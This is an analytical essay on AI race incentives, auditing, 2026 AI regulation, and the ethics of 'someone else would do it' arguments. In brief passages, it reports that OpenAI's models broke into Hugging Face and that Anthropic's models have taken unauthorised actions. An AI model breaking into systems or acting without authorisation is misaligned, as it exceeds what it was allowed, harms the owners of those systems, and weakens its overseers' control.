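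Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz agrees and calls liability vital but insufficient. Lawsuits are least effective at deterring companies from risking the most serious harms, because no company can pay more than it owns.

### Penalties and rewards in a race

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added penalties and rewards to their race model. When unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, that model's dilemma zone covers risks from 0.33 to 0.78.

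The incentives in this version come from rivals and affect speed instead of money. A safe company can slow an unsafe one, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up another safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the company that takes it.

Speed matters most because the prize is so large. In the main example, an unsafe company racing against a safe one earns 2.4 per round from sales, while the prize is worth 150 per round before allowing for a setback. Taking away a round's earnings whenever the company is caught therefore changes little. Similarly, a fine equal to a few months' profit may not deter a developer that expects to dominate a market for years.

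Suppose a penalty slows both companies by the same amount, *a*, and an unsafe company is *s* times as fast as a safe one. In a long race, safe companies that punish have the advantage over unsafe ones when the risk is above roughly

1 − 1 / (3*s* − 2*a*)

With *s* at 1.5, this threshold is 0.78 without a penalty and 0.67 when *a* is 0.75. When *a* is 1.5, both companies stop and the threshold falls to 0.33. When *a* is 0.75, the unsafe company still wins, but it takes so much longer that winning is worth less per round. A penalty can therefore work even when it hurts the company imposing it as much as the company being punished.

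Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the recipient gains 3 and the giver loses 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44, but if gain and loss are equal, it stays at 0.78. Companies that accept rewards without giving any do better than those that give them, so givers remain rare. A government that paid the rewards out of taxes would avoid this second free-rider problem.

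Penalties can lower total welfare when the risk is low and punishing slows the punisher much less than the rival. Suppose a safe company can cut an unsafe rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 while its own falls only from 1 to 0.7. The safe company then wins the race, and safe behaviour spreads even at a risk of 0.2. But at that risk, two unsafe companies would each earn 0.6 of the prize rate, while two safe ones would each earn only 0.5. Rewards don't cause this over-regulation in the model. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows the risk, and penalties when it is clearly high.

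That advice is safer for companies than for everyone else, because the model still omits harm to outsiders. When that harm is large, a reward that is too small leaves outsiders at risk. Han and colleagues also acknowledge in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that most of these models assume the winner takes everything. If several developers can share the market, the prize is smaller, so an ordinary fine should deter more.

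### Penalties only for broken promises

A regulator that doesn't know the risk could let companies choose whether to commit to safety, and punish only those that break that commitment. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests this in the same race. Two companies can agree beforehand to be safe, and the agreement holds only if both accept it. A company that accepts and is then unsafe loses speed as a penalty, but one that openly refuses isn't penalised.

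This depends on companies that act safely with a partner that has pledged and unsafely with anyone else. Two such companies earn 0.5 each when both pledge. If one refuses, both act unsafely and each earns 0.75(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk. Refusing is better at a risk of 0.2, where each earns 0.6, but pledging is better at 0.5, where each would earn only 0.375 without it. Pledging becomes better when the risk rises above 1/3, which is also when safety becomes better for the two companies together, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk.

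The penalty has to be strong because, at a risk of 0.5, a company that pledged falsely and went unpunished would earn 0.75. When punishing is inefficient, some cheats survive in the model. The results are similar whether the other company or an outside institution imposes the penalty.

Like the earlier study, this one leaves out people outside the race. If most of the harm would fall on job applicants, the vendors may never benefit from pledging. Freedom to refuse also works better in a race between two companies than in a race between six, where a single refusal could persuade the other five to be unsafe too.

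### How to pay an auditor

Governments that can't test AI themselves could license private auditors and require every developer to hire one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, asked how to pay these auditors so that they do the job well. In their model, a careful auditor spends 1 unit more than a careless one and finds 60% of unsafe companies, while a careless auditor finds none. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide whether to be safe.

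Suppose the risk is high enough to matter and companies are safe only when the auditor is careful. The table shows what each auditor earns if the government pays 1.2.

| Method of payment | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 |
| Fee withdrawn if the auditor misses unsafe companies | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty fails because a good auditor deters companies from being unsafe and then has nobody to catch. The auditor stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend the third method, which they call a "vigilant" incentive, because it pays the auditor for deterrence. The fee only has to exceed the extra cost of careful auditing.

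The method works less well in an industry that is already unsafe. If companies ignore the auditor, even a careful auditor fails to catch many of them and often loses the fee. With the numbers above, the fee would have to exceed about 2.8 to make careful auditing worthwhile. Such a high fee would also bring strict auditing to low-risk projects that don't need it.

Bova and colleagues say that the government must itself keep watching the market, because somebody has to discover what the auditors missed. Accidents will eventually expose some failures, but a catastrophe would expose them too late. The government could instead re-examine a random sample of models and withdraw the fee from any auditor that had overlooked a serious fault.

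### The rules in late 2026

Two laws with real penalties now apply to the leading developers.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it requires** | Documentation for general-purpose models, and risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable | A published safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports |
| **Highest fine** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
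| **Enforced by** | The European Commission's AI Office, since 2 August 2026 | California's attorney general, since 1 January 2026 |

As of early December 2026, neither law seems to have led to a publicly known fine against a frontier developer. The EU's duties on model developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

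The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's for a big developer. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. An EU fine of 3% would be about $2 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million, which the company takes in roughly every eight minutes. The EU's AI Office can also inspect models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Losing access to the European market could cost a developer more than any fine, and would stop it from winning customers there from careful rivals.

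But the AI Office may not have enough information to use these powers. Stan reports that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026). National authorities, which will enforce many of the rules on particular uses of AI, are also behind. By March, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

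The AI Act treats software that sorts job applications as high-risk, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for such systems until 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the amendment only delayed the rules and did little to reduce their burden. The delay also means that careful vendors of hiring software must compete for another year or more against rivals that need not test for bias.

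SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own framework and lets the state fine it for breaking that framework, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. These rules resemble the voluntary commitments in the race model, except that large developers cannot opt out. They can still reduce their chance of a fine by promising less. A stricter bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

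SB 53 is more useful as a source of information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. The first official summary of safety incidents is due from January 2027. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so a developer would gain little by leaving California for either state.

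Congress has passed no comparable law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains promises by companies, and a House draft would override state AI laws for three years. Meanwhile, White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that a California proposal presented on 7 December would limit the computing resources developers can use. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that this bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power spent on AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for research. An authority can measure computing power more easily than safety, but it would still have to decide which work counts as research.

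### What Amodei's five principles would change

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. Some would affect the incentive to defect much more than others.

A **risk assessment** law would require every developer to study the dangers of its models. A company might become more careful if it learned that an accident would harm it more than it had thought. But a company that already knows the danger and expects others to bear the harm would gain as much as before from cutting corners, unless a bad assessment had consequences for it.

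**Testing and auditing** could supply those consequences. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. A company that skipped precautions to be first would then risk being unable to sell its model, so it would gain less by defecting. The tests would have to be good, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them without making it safer.

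**Embedded evaluators** would make defection easier to detect, including shortcuts a company takes with models it uses only internally. If they raised the chance of discovery from 25% to 75%, a fine a third as large would deter the same violation. The evaluators would also give each company better evidence that its rivals were complying.

**A speed limit on AI building AI** is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all the work of making better AI. Such a limit might achieve more than a fine, because the unsafe company in Han and colleagues' race wins by finishing sooner. If the law held every company to a speed that a careful one could manage, a safe company and an unsafe one would finish together and split the prize. The safe company would get 1/2 and the unsafe one (1 − *p*)/2, so taking risks would gain the unsafe company only the money it saved on precautions.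 But if it could still go 5% faster, it would do better by taking risks than by being safe whenever the risk was below about 52%.

**Pacing the frontier** would apply the same idea to how fast the most capable models improve. Under Amodei's plan, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own. A law would make its American rivals wait too, so competition with them would no longer be a reason to stop at 14 days.

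Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, so that states can go further. Companies would then face different rules in different states, but a weak federal law would not override a stronger state one.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already does much of what the plan would require, so its rivals would have more to change. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a similar complaint about the September essay, arguing that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage.

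A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be good for the public, so asking what the company would give up is more useful than asking whether it would benefit. A firm that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for a single federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits, but Amodei opposes both. Companies can also capture rules by weakening them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. Blocking every law a company supports would therefore not keep companies from shaping the law.

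The risk continues after a law passes, because few people understand frontier AI and they move between the same employers. Among those who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives AI incident reports. Such moves are normal in a small field and don't prove that anyone acted improperly, but they are a good reason to require a waiting period before regulators can join companies they have overseen.

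### Who should set the pace?

Karpf's main objection is that the AI industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. Bank examiners have the force of government behind them. Karpf expects monitoring without it to end more like Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, where both companies collapsed after an accounting scandal.

Pay is part of the problem. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that while working alongside Anthropic's staff will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's investors pay the evaluator a matching salary, the evaluator depends on the investors instead.

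Amodei's November proposal would require evaluators by law, so a company could no longer send them away, but it leaves open who would pay them. The government could charge developers a levy and use it to pay evaluators a fee, which they would lose if they missed something serious. Good salaries are affordable, since two hundred evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year, or about 0.12% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

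Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. That would not require a new law, and companies would have less influence over it than over legislation. But the commission mostly acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is better placed to punish a vendor that lies about its bias tests than to limit the pace of AI research.

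### Small firms and slow laws

Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million audit takes 1% of the revenue of a company with $500 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one with $50 billion. Strict rules can therefore protect large developers from new competitors, even if nobody intended it.

Most of the current laws try to limit this effect. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Under the AI Act, a small company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems faces the lower of two maximum fines, while a large one faces the higher. But a small vendor's biased hiring tool harms each applicant as much as a large vendor's, and exemptions could let careless firms below the threshold undercut careful ones. A public testing service, free for small firms, would reduce their burden without lowering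 the standard.

Laws also take years to pass, while AI changes within months. In 1980, the theorist David Collingridge wrote that nobody knows what harm a technology will do while it is new, and that by the time they know, it is hard to control. Amodei used this argument to explain why Anthropic supported only transparency laws until 2025. By June 2026, he thought the dangers were clear enough to justify binding rules, and worried that even the early steps were at least a year late.

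SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations for training a model could go out of date in the same way. If better methods let companies build dangerous models with less computing power, the law won't cover those models.

Legislators can reduce the delay by setting the goal in law and letting an agency update the tests and thresholds. In Bova and colleagues' model, competing private auditors balance safety against over-regulation better than a government that regulates companies directly. But letting an agency change the rules gives companies another opportunity to influence them, since lobbying an agency over a technical threshold attracts less attention than lobbying a legislature. The agency should therefore have to publish the evidence for each change, and a change that weakens a rule could expire unless the legislature approves it.

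## Does it excuse anyone that someone else would do it?

A law that bound every vendor would also remove a common excuse. At present, an engineer who refuses to finish a biased hiring tool can expect somebody else to finish it, and may conclude that there is nothing wrong with doing the work. This is the replaceability argument:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the same work.
2. So the result will be the same whether I refuse or not.
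3. An act is wrong only if it makes the result worse.
4. So I do nothing wrong by doing the work.

Companies and governments usually go further and claim that taking part makes things better. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders believed "we could reduce the overall risk from AI", compared with a world without the company. The argument for a national AI programme is similar. In the September essay, Amodei warned that not building AI might leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The company's excuse therefore depends on its participation doing some good, whereas the engineer's depends on refusal doing none.

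### When does refusing change nothing?

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Supporters of British arms sales to South Africa argued this way too. Glover points out that a hired killer or a guard at Bergen-Belsen could make the same argument. Few people would accept it from them, but a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would find it hard to refute.

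Glover's main reply is that step 2 seldom follows from step 1, because refusing has side effects. The scientist could do more useful research instead. A refusal on principle may make the work less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without seeming hypocritical. Refusals can also encourage further refusals, which Glover calls a spiral. If the vendor of the hiring tool needs two months to replace its engineer, and the tool would wrongly reject 100 applicants a month, the engineer's refusal spares about 200 people.

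Governments can also make step 1 less true. In 1977, two years after Glover's essay, the United Nations Security Council imposed a binding arms embargo on South Africa. Some states evaded the embargo, but a government could no longer assume that others would openly sell the arms it refused to sell.

Side effects don't always decide the matter. Glover imagines a scientist with a large family, no influence on colleagues and hardly any chance of other work. The consequences might favour taking the job, but many people would still say that the scientist should not do such work, whatever others do. Glover names this view after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie might come into the world, but not through him.

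Glover objects that other people may suffer when we refuse to do wrong ourselves. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, and a traveller can save nineteen by shooting one himself. Glover thinks we can admire a person who can't bring himself to shoot and still consider the refusal a mistake. A company that builds dangerous AI to keep a worse company from doing so sees itself in much the same position as the traveller. But unlike the traveller, who knows what the soldiers will do, the company has to guess what its rivals will do years ahead.

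### Can an act be wrong if it makes no difference?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects step 3. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet it is absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

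This requires a way to decide whose acts belong to the set. Parfit suggests the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. But if a company needs 50 engineers and 500 are willing, any 451 of them could stop the project by refusing, so there is no single smallest group. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why people whose acts make no difference should count as members, and notes that Parfit later admitted his rules left out the acts he wanted to include.

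Nefsky also considers Christopher Kutz's theory that people act together if each intends to do their part in a shared project. This fits the employees of an AI company better than it fits motorists, who pollute the same air without a common aim. But Nefsky doubts that the theory shows people should refuse to do their part. For example, if your friend spreads a picnic blanket over somebody's flowers while you fetch the drinks, you may owe the gardener an apology even though you did nothing wrong.

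The wish to express disapproval may not give an engineer enough reason to refuse, because there are other ways to express it. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, replies to similar proposals that a person could express the same thing with a banner. Similarly, an engineer could wear a badge opposing the biased tool and still finish building it. Nefsky concludes that we first have to explain how a single act could help to bring about the result, and suggests that it may do so even if it does not make the difference by itself.

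Parfit changed his mind too. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He now judged each person by what they had reason to believe. If refusing would do no harm and there is the slightest chance that enough others will refuse, a consequentialist should refuse. If the two killers agreed beforehand, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to shoot. Engineers who assure one another that somebody will build the tool anyway may have a similar effect, since each makes the others less likely to refuse.

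### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that people who think their acts make no difference often overlook a small chance that they do. In his example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so only every 25th purchase leads to another order. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more deaths. The expected harm is therefore one chicken's death, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken for each one sold.

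Suppose a vendor needs 50 of the 1,000 qualified engineers to build a tool that will wrong 1,000 applicants. One engineer's consent determines whether the tool is built only if exactly 49 of the other 999 are willing. If the engineer considers every number from 0 to 999 equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 1,000, and the expected harm of consenting is one wronged applicant.

But an engineer who knows that about half of the others are willing can be almost certain that the number of willing others is not exactly 49, so the expected harm is close to zero. Budolfson (2018) argues against Kagan's kind of reply in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains, someone who learns about the buffers in a supply chain may have good reason to think the threshold is far away. A large supply of willing engineers is such a buffer.

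Nefsky raises a dilemma in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. Ms. Lavish drives her large car for fun almost every Sunday. Ms. Green hardly ever drives, but occasionally takes her old car to the woods to go hiking. If one of Lavish's trips and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment, they have the same expected value. Either the chance of doing harm is too small to make Lavish's trip wrong, or Green's trip is wrong too. Similarly, if we judge by expected harm, we must judge an afternoon's work on a careless project the same way whether the engineer does it once or makes a career of such projects. The dilemma is a good reason not to base all of ethics on expected harm, but an engineer can still use Kagan's calculation to check whether refusing would really change nothing.

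Some effects are certain but too small to notice. In Glover's example, 100 bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice losing one bean, but the villagers go as hungry as they did the first week. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. If 100 vendors sell tools that each slightly reduce the same applicants' chances, none of them can count its own share of the harm as zero.

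### Must the careful do more because others do less?

Suppose protecting the public requires $500 million of safety research, and each of five developers should pay $100 million, but two pay nothing. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that a principle of doing good should not demand more of those who comply than it would if everyone complied. On this view, the other three still owe only $100 million each, which leaves the research $200 million short.

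*Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) objects that the people in need should not have to suffer for others' failings either, and would suffer far more. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts part of each position. On this view, the three careful developers would have to cover the gap, at about $167 million each, but the other two would wrong them as well as the public. Finley calls the wrong to the careful developers "burden dumping".

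The practical difference between doing one's fair share and taking up the slack for others may be smaller than it looks. *The limits of nonideal duties* argues that fair shares, properly understood, may give rise to duties to third parties at least as extensive as a duty to take up the slack. Stemplowska's *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, which is about refugees, describes a version of the fair-share view in which people have a humanitarian obligation to do more but may not be forced to. For AI, this could mean that a government has no right to make careful companies cover what careless ones owe, although the careful ones ought to help if they can.

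Murphy's principle does little to excuse a vendor that sells a biased tool, because it limits how much good we have to do for others, and the vendor is harming people itself. The principle also sets only an upper limit, so a rival's failure to do its share is no reason to do less than one's own.

### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can also become unclear inside a company. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died, between 1985 and 1987. Faulty software, missing safety devices, poor testing and slow reactions to the first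 reports all contributed, and no single person controlled all of them.

People may take less care when they share a task. Suppose five people check the hiring tool one after another. If each works carefully and has a 50% chance of finding the bias, the chance that all five miss it is 3%. If each relies on the other four and has a 10% chance of finding it, that figure rises to 59%.

Small risks also add up across an organisation. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If 100 reactors each have 1,000 parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, we should expect one about every ten days. Yet each engineer could say the risk from their own part was negligible.

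Sharing a task does not divide the blame into fixed portions, so two people who shoot the same man are not each guilty of half a murder. Thompson argued that officials remain personally responsible for what they contribute, and later that organisations should make particular people responsible for finding and correcting organisational flaws. Nissenbaum called for clear standards of care in software development and for strict liability, which makes producers pay for harm their products cause even if nobody can prove carelessness.

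The vendor of the hiring tool could require one manager to sign a statement that the tool has passed its bias test, and give that manager the power to stop its release. The manager would need this power, because otherwise they could only be blamed afterwards for a release they couldn't prevent. Engineers would send their objections to the manager in writing, so nobody could later claim not to have known about them. A second person would look for faults that arise between teams, such as a change to the data after the test.

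### Testing "better us than them"

A careful company reduces the overall risk only if it is enough safer than its rivals to offset the risk it adds by speeding up the race. Suppose a careless developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 12% chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls from 20% to 16%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and raises both figures by five percentage points, the average risk is 21%, higher than if the company had stayed out.

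The evidence that Anthropic behaves differently is mixed. It gave METR broader access than OpenAI gives its evaluators, and it delayed a model when no incident had forced it to. Amodei says it has also given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead many times. However, its models have taken unauthorised actions too, and OpenAI scored highest in the study of the White House commitments. A company can also do good by influencing others. OpenAI named its embedded assessors a month after Anthropic announced METR's access, which fits Amodei's "race to the top", but political pressure could also explain it.

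Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. The size of this effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same years without Anthropic. METR's estimate of the company's own speed-up doesn't measure how fast its rivals would have moved without it. But the faster a company advances, the more good its careful conduct has to do to offset the pressure it puts on others.

A company also has to be willing to stop, because its estimate of the risks may be wrong. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if safe AI proved impossible. Outsiders could more easily hold the company to that promise if it named in advance the findings that would make it stop. The pause rule it dropped in February 2026 partly did this.

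The atomic bomb shows how hard it can be to stop work on a weapon after the original reason for building it is gone. An article in Philosophy Now observes that a weapon made for a good reason can later be used for bad ones. It discusses the physicist Leo Szilard, who pressed for research on the bomb from 1935 to 1942. Szilard feared that Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered before the American bomb was ready, but the work continued, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb project, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

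Someone deciding whether to join an AI company faces a smaller version of the same question. An applicant who excuses the harm by saying that someone else would do it can't also take full credit for the good, because replaceability applies to both. If a safety researcher would do work worth 10 and the next candidate would do work worth 9, the company gains only 1 by hiring the first. In another of Parfit's examples, four people are enough to save 100 trapped miners, so a fifth should save ten other people elsewhere instead. Researchers have a better case for joining if they have a rare skill or would raise objections that other candidates would keep to themselves. They have a weaker case if their work would mainly make models more capable, especially if they would be hard to replace.

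### Does the theory itself provide an excuse?

The payoff tables show only what each player gains. The table for the two engineers, for example, leaves out what the rejected applicants lose, so we can use it to explain why an engineer might finish the tool but not to judge whether that is right. This limit matters because describing AI ethics as a collective action problem could make careless development seem inevitable.

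The theory supports a limited excuse. According to *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever I do, there is no point in my trying to cooperate, and the others are at fault. A company could use this excuse if it were willing to slow down with its rivals but would achieve nothing by slowing down alone. The excuse fails if the company would cut corners even when it was sure that its rivals would cooperate, because then it isn't acting out of fear of them.

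Even a sincere company may have more to do. Parfit argued in 1984 that making the best choice given what others are doing is not always enough. People should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and if they can persuade that group to act, they should. A company that can't safely slow down alone can still state publicly the terms on which it would, accept inspection, and support a law that binds its rivals too. If it lobbies against such a law, it can no longer use those rivals as an excuse.
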